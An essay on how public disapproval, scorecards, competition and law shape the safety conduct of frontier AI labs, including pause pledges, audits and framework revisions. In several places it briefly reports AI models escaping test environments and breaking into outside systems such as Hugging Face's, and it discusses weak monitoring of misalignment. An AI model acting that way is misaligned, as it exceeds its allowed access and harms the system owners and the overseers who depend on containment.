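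Many people who tried Claude kept ChatGPT, though they used it less. Apptopia (2026) found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. This was unusual, because people who tried other new chatbots generally ended up using their old one more. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that consumer use broadened across age groups in the quarter of the boycott. Mehta's *ChatGPT's market share slips below 50% for first time* (2026) reported in June that ChatGPT had lost its majority of the global market but had also reached a billion monthly users.

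The boycott could in principle have cost OpenAI more than the contract was worth, but it probably cost less. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, puts the contract at up to $200 million, and OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) puts the campaign at over 1.5 million people. If all of them had cancelled a $20-a-month subscription, OpenAI would have lost $360 million over a year. If only one in ten had done so, it would have lost $36 million. The lower figure is more plausible, because most people use ChatGPT for free and joining a campaign doesn't always mean cancelling a subscription.

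Within days, Altman wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and that it planned to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens. OpenAI kept the contract, with changed terms.

This boycott was unusually easy because OpenAI had announced the contract itself, a rival had just turned down similar work, and users could switch in a few minutes. The protest was also about what the military might do with a model, rather than whether a lab had tested it properly. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Those incidents are much closer to risky lab conduct, but no comparable boycott seems to have followed.

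### Unease that costs nothing

Many more people worry about AI than boycott it. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, while 10% were more excited than concerned. A year later, ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users. People who worry about AI but keep using a lab's products, and would still work for the lab or buy its shares, impose no loss on it.

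General unease about AI also gives a lab little reason to behave better than its rivals. Because the unease is about the whole industry, a lab that delays a model for extra tests bears all the losses from the delay but gets only a small part of any improvement in the industry's reputation. The anger at OpenAI was more effective because it focused on one company, and Anthropic gained customers by acting differently.

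Public unease may affect AI companies more through politics than through boycotts. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon's resignation by announcing that he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Supporting such a bill is easier for a voter than giving up a useful chatbot, so polls may predict votes better than they predict boycotts.

### Does shame make money more expensive?

The best-known evidence on shame and investment concerns alcohol, tobacco and gambling. *The Price of Sin* (2009), by the economists Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk, compared American companies in these industries with otherwise similar ones. Pension funds and other institutions that answer to the public held fewer of their shares, and fewer stock analysts followed them. The shares also returned roughly 3 percentage points more a year. Hong and Kacperczyk attribute the higher returns to investors who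 avoid these shares, which lowers the price and lets other investors buy the same profits for less.

Raising money costs a company more when investors require a higher return. Suppose a company will earn $10 billion a year indefinitely. If investors require a 10% return, the company is worth 10/0.10 = $100 billion. If they require 13%, it is worth 10/0.13, or about $77 billion. To raise $10 billion for new computers, its owners would have to give up 13% of the company instead of 10%. This would annoy a growing lab but give it little reason to stop.

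Later research makes even that effect doubtful. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi argued in 2017 that the extra return disappears after accounting for the high profits and cautious investment typical of sin companies. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated that ethical investors would need to hold more than 80% of all investable wealth to change a shunned company's cost of capital by more than one percentage point. When some investors refuse to buy, others usually buy the shares at the lower price, so disapproval would have to be nearly as universal among investors as among researchers to have much effect.

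Little evidence suggests that stigma has kept investors away from frontier labs. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion that September, and the company filed to go public in October 2026, after its models had broken into outside systems and Coxon had accused it of recklessness. An investor might still demand a discount for fear of lawsuits or an accident, but that discount would reflect expected losses and would remain even if nobody thought worse of the company.

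### Scoring the promises

Scorecards help people direct disapproval at specific companies by showing which ones keep their promises. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed later. The commitments included searching their models for dangerous flaws, reporting publicly on what the models can and cannot do, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

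Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024, and two researchers independently scored all 480 company-question pairs. The two agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI met 25 of the 30 criteria, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80% and Google 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. The average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps promote their products. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority or resources.

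These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to explain how it secures its model weights. A company can also earn a point by publishing evidence, even if its wider behaviour hardly supports that point. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

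Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Peer pressure and the forum's published guidance may have helped. But the promises also fit these companies' work better. Wang and colleagues point out that a duty to secure model weights makes little sense for a firm that largely does not develop models.

The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies on more than their promises. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including dangerous-capability tests, whistleblower protection and plans for preventing human extinction. The experts used public evidence up to 3 June and answers to a questionnaire, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

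| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The companies got their worst grades for existential safety, meaning their plans to keep control of AI that could threaten humanity. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. The reviewers also found that the four highest-ranked companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

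The Future of Life Institute (2026) says it wants to create "reputational pressure" to offset commercial incentives. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its graders share its worries. The French company Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises models that customers can download and adapt with their own safeguards. These are fair reasons to treat the exact grades with caution, but they don't explain why Anthropic promised to pause and then withdrew the promise.

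Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was affecting companies' internal discussions, noting that five of the nine had answered it, though hardly any had shown interest at first. The four that did not respond, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, include most of the companies with the worst grades. Most scores have risen slightly since July 2025, but the indicators have also changed a little, and nobody can tell how much of the rise comes from the pressure.

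Scorecards can also work indirectly by supplying campaigners with facts. Wang and colleagues cite a study of an older index that ranks technology companies on users' rights. The study's author concluded from interviews with 11 companies and 14 campaign groups that the rankings had given social movements clear, newsworthy material.

### What outsiders cannot see

A scorecard that relies on published evidence cannot detect a breach that a lab does not disclose. A lab's most capable model is often one it has not released. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model, more powerful than the one it had just launched, had produced a proof for one of mathematics' most famous problems. Outsiders learned about the model because OpenAI had an achievement to announce. They would not have been told if staff had been using it without proper safeguards.

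Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an internal system called "Model 2", slightly more capable overall than the company's Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked that conclusion for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They read the internal version of the report, including details that Anthropic had withheld from the public.

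Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld examples also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader with only the public version would therefore have judged the company too favorably.

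Jurkovic and colleagues had access only to the report, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or stopped its publication. It did neither, and they made only minor changes in response to its comments. A lab that invites criticism on these terms deserves some credit, but a reviewer who needs the lab's permission to publish is in a weak position to shame it.

Anthropic then gave METR much wider access. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that from October six METR staff could use Anthropic's internal tools almost as freely as its own risk team. Anthropic could redact non-public information from their risk analysis but could not veto its publication. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used extensive private data and again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low.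 But it also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Outsiders could not have confidently made that criticism from published test scores.

Outside evaluators need a lab's consent to study the AI agents it uses internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risks from their internal agents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A lab with worse practices can decline, and the public may not hold that against it. This may soon change in the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

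Even an auditor with full access may struggle to say what counts as a breach. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standard claims that an outsider could check. A lab accused of testing too little can reply that experts disagree about how much is enough, which makes the accusation easier to dispute than a positive drug test.

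### Where labs have given way

When labs have given in to disapproval, the issue has mostly been documents and contract terms. OpenAI dropped a threat against departing staff and promised to add a clause on surveillance, and xAI published a model card it had left out. In each case, outsiders could point to a specific text or its absence, and the company could fix the problem within weeks without delaying a product.

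Disapproval has done much less to keep labs out of profitable work. Military contracts once carried enough stigma that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all banned military uses of their models. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic had been working for the Pentagon until February 2026, when it refused two particular uses. When several respected companies do the same thing, each has less reason to fear being singled out.

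Stigma's effect on the pace of development is harder to judge. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training in 2026 to improve safety, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Shame is only one possible reason, because the labs also had to worry about lawsuits, regulators and their own security. Both continued to release stronger models.

Lab leaders now describe the danger in terms that once came mainly from their critics. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved the problem well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. But the New York legislator Alex Bores told his followers to watch what companies pay their lobbyists to do, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Admitting the danger may even improve a lab's reputation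 for candour, while an audit could reveal something damaging.

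## How does competition wear norms down?

Lab leaders who warn about advanced AI usually add that no company can afford to slow down alone. As the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found, the leading labs have already retreated from their pledges to pause. Competition can cause this kind of norm erosion in at least four ways:

- Following the rule costs a firm customers, so firms that follow it shrink or close.
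- Each breach that others can see makes them less sure that anyone still complies.
- Firms rewrite the rule until it permits what they already do.
- The people who ought to punish a breach come to depend on whoever commits it.

Better detection helps when firms break a rule in secret, but it can backfire when firms comply only because they think everyone else does.

### Honest firms lose ground

In the earlier example of repeated dealings, good standing was worth 10 a round and a breach gained 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, an offender stood to lose up to 90. Competition can lower the discount factor, because a firm that may go out of business next year has little reason to care about its standing in five years. If the factor falls to 0.6, the maximum loss is 0.6 × 10/0.4 = 15, which is less than the gain of 20, so the norm fails even if others see every breach. With these numbers, it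 fails whenever the factor is below two-thirds.

A norm can also lose ground without any firm abandoning it. Suppose firms that follow the norm serve half a market and lose 5% of their customers each year to rivals that don't. After ten years they serve 50% × 0.95¹⁰, or about 30%, of the market. New firms then copy the rivals that gained customers.

The economist Andrei Shleifer made the general argument in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004). An importer who bribes customs officers pays less duty and can undercut an honest one, who must then pay bribes too or lose the business. Shleifer applied the same reasoning to child labour, executive pay, manipulated earnings and the commercial ventures of universities. He thought people often blame greed for conduct that competition would force on owners with ordinary morals. He also thought competition might improve ethics in the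 long run, because it makes societies richer and richer people can better afford to behave well. Posner and Rasmusen suspected that wealth instead weakens norms, because it buys people privacy. Shleifer's short article uses examples to show how the pressure could work, but it doesn't measure it.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined whether competition leads businesses to break rules, using 28 million vehicle-emissions tests at more than 11,000 private testing stations in New York State. Drivers want their cars to pass, and stations can illegally pass cars that should fail. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The number of nearby competitors was not randomly assigned, so other features of areas with many stations may explain part of the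 difference. The state also restricted test prices, so leniency was one of the few ways stations could attract drivers.

Laboratory evidence also suggests that competition worsens behaviour, but much more weakly. For *Competition and Moral Behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) invited research teams to design experiments testing this. They randomly picked 45 of the 95 designs and ran them online with 18,123 participants. On average, competition made behaviour worse by just under a tenth of a standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the competitive condition would behave worse than one from the other condition about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect. Results also varied a lot between designs, so a single experiment on this question is weak evidence.

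The small effect does not contradict the evidence from the testing stations. Participants in an online experiment play for a few minutes, for small sums, and none of them goes out of business for being honest. Huber and colleagues could therefore measure how competition changes a person's choices, but not how a market replaces honest firms with dishonest ones, which can happen even if no one's character changes.

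### How one breach leads to another

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter assumed that people differ in how many others must do something before they join in. Suppose ten firms all follow a norm. The first will break it whatever the others do, the second will break it once one other firm has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, which will break it only after the other nine have. The first breach triggers the second, which triggers the third, until all ten firms have broken the norm.

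If the second firm's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first firm still breaks the norm, but no other firm follows because one breach is no longer enough to move any of them. An observer would probably call the first industry corrupt and the second honest with one rogue, although they differ only slightly in the attitude of one firm. The number of breaches is therefore a poor guide to how much firms care about a norm, and persuading one wavering firm early may achieve more than lecturing firms already committed to the norm.

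Only breaches that others know about count towards a threshold. Exposing an offender risks disgracing it, but also shows everyone else that the norm is weaker than they thought. A scorecard that fails most of an industry may likewise reassure the worst firms that most others are failing too.

In *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) showed how quickly such beliefs can change. Two weeks before the 2016 US presidential election, they offered people in eight strongly Republican states a small payment for authorising a donation to an anti-immigration group. Among participants who believed their choice was completely anonymous, 54% accepted, compared with 34% of those told that a researcher might contact them about it. In another group, who were first told that Donald Trump was certain to win their state, the gap between private and public choices practically disappeared.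 After Trump won the election, it disappeared even among people who hadn't been given that forecast.

The news changed what people thought their neighbours would tolerate. It did not make them more hostile to immigrants, since their willingness to accept in private had not risen. The experiment concerned opinions rather than business, and the participants risked only brief embarrassment. A company with billions at stake would presumably want better evidence before it abandoned a norm, though it would also have more to gain.

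### Changing the rule and needing the offender

People can also wear down a norm while believing that they follow it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had designed the seals so that hot gas would not damage them. Gas damaged one on a flight in 1981, but the shuttle returned safely, and NASA came to treat a certain amount of damage as acceptable, then accepted more after later flights. In January 1986 a seal failed and all seven astronauts died. NASA was under pressure to keep to its launch schedule, and each revision of the standard seemed reasonable to the engineers who made it. The revisions didn't require anyone to break a rule, so nobody felt guilty or had anything to report.

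The testing stations New York relied on to catch polluting cars had a different weakness, because the drivers whose cars they tested also paid them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a remedy for the same problem among 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The White House's plan to have frontier developers hire outside auditors could have the same problem if the developers choose and pay them.

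AI companies have also made much larger groups dependent on them. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on optimism about AI. Many voters and politicians who might want to punish a lab would therefore lose savings or tax revenue if the punishment worked.

### When competition rewards restraint

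Competition can also strengthen a norm, because customers can punish a firm only if they have a competitor to switch to. Users who left ChatGPT over OpenAI's military contract could switch to Claude within minutes. Competing firms also watch each other, which makes violations more likely to be detected.

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade for hygiene. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) later showed that the grades probably did not cause the fall in illness, because a large salmonella outbreak had raised the earlier figures across southern California. The grades did give restaurants a reason to compete for better scores, whether or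 not diners became healthier.

Competition made testing businesses in New York more lenient because drivers wanted to pass, but it made restaurants in Los Angeles cleaner because diners wanted clean kitchens. Airlines are more like restaurants, because passengers are themselves at risk in a crash. Nick Reese, a former US official, suggests judging success in AI as we do for airlines, by punctuality and the absence of crashes (quoted in Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

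The comparison works for only some of the risks from AI. Companies will pay more for a coding agent that doesn't delete their files, so labs have a commercial reason to prevent that. But if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims won't be the lab's customers. Buyers also can't see how carefully a lab guards its unreleased models. Competition is therefore likely to reward precautions that buyers notice and benefit from, and to penalise other precautions.

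Labs do sometimes copy each other's restraint. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its own in September 2023, and that some companies later added comparable filters against biological weapons. Anthropic had hoped for such a "race to the top". Threshold models can describe this too, since one company's promise can make the next more willing to promise. But the 2023 promises concerned models that did not yet exist, so companies gave up little by making them.

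### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic originally wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before the next level. Competitors' conduct played only a small part in the policy. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

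Since 24 February 2026, Anthropic's commitments have depended much more on its competitors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) commits the company to delaying highly capable models in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the second, it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make a convincing case for safety, in which case it will match them. If a rival only introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay.

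These conditions don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation that people who worry about a race mostly have in mind. Anthropic put its recommendations for that case in a list of what the whole industry should do, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason was "a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said that "this situation has not yet arisen" but that it seemed likely enough to prepare for, so no rival's breach had forced the change. In Granovetter's terms, Anthropic moved before its threshold was reached because it expected others to move.

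Besides competition, Anthropic blamed ambiguous tests, which often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and a political climate hostile to regulation. It also said in its announcement that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND had described its highest security standard as "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. A pause until such security existed could have lasted for years. Anthropic had put off working out the details of its strictest safety levels, so it learned how hard the promise might be to keep only as its models approached those levels.

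Anthropic could have kept the pledge on paper by defining the later levels so loosely that it would always meet them. It said it rejected this because it would undermine the policy's purpose. An open retreat is better than a disguised one because outsiders can see what they have lost. But it also gives other labs an excuse, since nobody will expect them to keep such a promise if the lab best known for caution cannot. Semafor reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything.

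The policy has kept changing. The table follows the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), except for the first row.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic commits to pausing if its safeguards fall behind |
| 14 May 2025 | Security for models at the third safety level no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 24 February 2026 | The commitment to delay comes to depend mainly on competitors |
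| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic revises the threshold for automated AI research and adds that it may pause in other situations too |
| 29 April 2026 | Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, gains the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic revises the automated-research threshold again, and guarantees the complete risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

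Some of these changes tightened the policy, and others are hard to classify. The new weapons threshold is harder to meet in one way, because the model must be able to replace scarce experts. But it is easier to meet in another, because the weapon need only threaten as much harm as COVID-19, and earlier it had to threaten far more. Anthropic now also writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations other than the two it lists, though this doesn't oblige it to pause.

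The automated-research threshold shows why outsiders find such changes hard to judge. In February, a model would have crossed it if it could compress two years of earlier AI progress into one. Since July, Anthropic has looked for either models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or a doubling in the overall pace of progress that AI plausibly caused. Suppose AI progress holds steady at 10 units a year but would have slowed to 4 without help from AI models. The models have then made progress two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be, but the second test is not met because the overall pace has not doubled. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, which steady progress is not. That argument is coherent, as were those of NASA's engineers, but Anthropic made it when its models were already close enough for METR to think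 it plausible that they had crossed an early-warning threshold.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third level to exclude some insiders, saying they had little bearing on the dangers in question. It first applied that level's safeguards to a model the same month. Anthropic's explanation may be right, but the timing raises a similar doubt, because a company is most likely to notice that a rule is too strict when it is about to have to follow it.

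### OpenAI's clause on rivals

About six months after Anthropic's footnote, OpenAI gave itself a similar exception. On 15 April 2025, it announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception the next day.

The full clause is stricter than that sentence alone. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to first rigorously confirm that a rival has released or developed such a system. OpenAI may then relax its safeguards only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any such change so far, and it wrote in 2026 that the framework remained the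 foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

These conditions would slow a decline in safeguards but not prevent it. If safeguards were rated from 0 to 10 and OpenAI were at 8 when a competitor released a dangerous model at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the competitor. If the next competitor went down to 1, OpenAI could drop to 2. Other developers' safeguards would fall to just above those of the least careful one.

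The requirement not to add meaningful risk also becomes easier to satisfy as more companies breach the norm. Once criminals can get dangerous help from one unprotected model, a second adds less to the danger than the first did. Each lab can truthfully call its own contribution small, although the total may be large. The duty to acknowledge a change is still valuable because it prevents labs from backing away from the norm in secret. But labs that were waiting for another to back away first will also see the acknowledgment.

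The 2025 update also narrowed the framework by removing the risk that models could manipulate people's opinions, which OpenAI moved to its other policies. OpenAI said this risk did not fit its definition of severe harm.

### Asking for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, employees of competing labs published a joint petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The petition described each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing it deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the labs wanted a neutral body that could verify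 a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

The petition had 1,171 signatures at first and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to a count quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind signed on the first day. The staff numbers came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough.

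OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and OpenAI had helped with its wording, so signing it was not an act of defiance. But each lab's staff learned from the signatures that their counterparts elsewhere were worried too, which may make them readier to support restraint. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, objected that the text was too soft about that danger. The petition may also have had the less welcome effect of letting a company carry on without breaking a norm, since more than a thousand insiders agreed that no company can be expected to slow down alone.

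Protesters in San Francisco had made a more specific demand earlier that month, that the head of every major lab commit publicly to pausing if every other major lab credibly did the same (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). This would be a small commitment for any one company, because none would have to pause alone. It would also be obvious which labs were refusing. But if every lab waits for all the others, none will start, so somebody would still have to set a date and check that everyone had stopped.

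On 6 September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further than the petition. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards, and that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". The same essay describes a collective action problem. OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier, but Pachocki did not think that greatly speeding up such research was the right choice for researchers collectively.

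Two days later US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, though he was not responding directly to Pachocki or the petition. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter. But in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI laws had just called on the labs to coordinate among themselves, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

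*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Their plans depended on one another's cooperation and partly on government rules. Within a week, chatbot subscribers had sued over what they called an illegal agreement between competitors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the responsibility back on the companies, telling them they did not need to wait for the government (Talk Radio 1190, *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"*, 17 September 2026).

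### Does slowing down alone only help careless rivals?

The labs' defence could be true. A careful lab that stops may lose customers, researchers and influence, while a careless one builds the dangerous system anyway. Whether stopping makes the world less safe depends on how much safer the careful lab would become with more time, how much less safe its rival is, and how much the delay changes who builds the system first.

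Suppose the first lab to build a very powerful system determines whether there is a catastrophe. A careful lab has a 60% chance of being first if it rushes, but its system would then have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Taking six more months would cut that risk to 4%. If its rival's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk if the careful lab rushes is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%. The table compares this with the total risk if it slows down, under different assumptions.

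| Risk from the rival's system | Careful lab's chance of being first if it slows | Total risk if it rushes | Total risk if it slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 14% | 12% |
| 20% | 30% | 14% | 15.2% |
| 12% | 30% | 10.8% | 9.6% |

The labs' defence holds only in the second row, where the rival is much more dangerous and the delay halves the careful lab's chance of being first. If the rival is only a little worse, slowing down is safer even when it probably means losing the race. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the rival wouldn't slow down too, but it shows that "someone worse will do it" doesn't by itself justify refusing to slow down. A lab would also have to estimate how much worse the rival is and how much sooner it would get there.

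Labs are poorly placed to make that estimate. Each has a commercial reason to believe it is more careful than its rivals, and Anthropic and OpenAI cannot both be much safer than the other. The argument also helps create the danger it describes, because if every lab hurries in the expectation that the others will, they all end up hurrying, even if each was reluctant.

The little experience so far suggests that a lab can show modest restraint and stay competitive. Anthropic found that it could introduce its third-level safeguards alone at "reasonable costs", and it remained one of the leading labs. OpenAI paused some of its own training after the Hugging Face break-in, yet in early September it released GPT-6 Astra, which many people hailed as a major advance. Huamani and Chan note that the leading AI start-ups could in theory slow down at any time. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tested a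 long pause. A filter against biological weapons or a few weeks without some training runs would set a lab back far less than a year's delay. Labs can most plausibly cite competition as a reason not to delay when the delay would be long and competitors are close behind.

In Bessent's version, the competitor is a rival country rather than a careless company, which makes restraint harder because no regulator has authority over both countries. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November he nevertheless announced a dialogue with China on "superintelligence", in which the two countries would share methods for testing models and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Exchanging warnings is much easier than agreeing to stop, since neither country gives up any progress. It is still unclear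 whether China would refuse a verified mutual pause, because neither government is publicly known to have proposed one to the other.

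## Does law strengthen stigma or weaken it?

Lab leaders who ask for common rules mostly want the state to stop careless rivals from gaining an advantage. But a new law would also affect the disapproval that already restrains the labs. It could make people more certain that a practice is wrong, or lead them to see the practice as something a company may do as long as it pays.

Law can help a norm in several ways. Legislators can define what counts as a breach, as the written list of banned substances did for doping. They can make organisations reveal information that outsiders would otherwise never learn, and protect people who report their employers. A law's expressive effect, its message about right and wrong, may also strengthen a norm.

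### One press release or 210 inspections

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, began issuing press releases that named employers with serious safety violations, generally when the penalties exceeded about $40,000. The economist Matthew Johnson used that cutoff as a natural experiment in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020). Employers fined just above the cutoff had probably behaved much like those fined just below it, but OSHA usually named only those above.

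Johnson then examined later inspections of other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Inspectors found 73% fewer violations near employers just above the cutoff than near those just below it. He calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

Publicity cannot replace inspections, because inspectors have to find the violations first. The releases also mentioned fines, so some employers may have feared OSHA more than disgrace. Johnson's evidence suggests employers mainly wanted to avoid costly reactions from their own workers. That is encouraging for AI, since frontier labs depend heavily on scarce staff. But reporters already follow these labs closely, so an official release would add little unless it revealed something new.

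### A fine of one franc

Some Swiss cantons used to fine citizens about one franc for not voting. In *Is There an Expressive Function of Law?* (2007), the economist Patricia Funk found that turnout fell by roughly 6 to 10 percentage points when cantons abolished the fine. The money itself should account for almost none of that drop, since hardly anyone would go to the polls to save a franc.

The most likely explanation is that people had taken the fine as a sign that voting was a duty. But cantons may have dropped the fine because their citizens already cared less about voting, or collecting it may have reminded people to vote. Still, the study is some of the best evidence that a penalty too small to deter anyone can support a norm.

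### When a fine becomes a price

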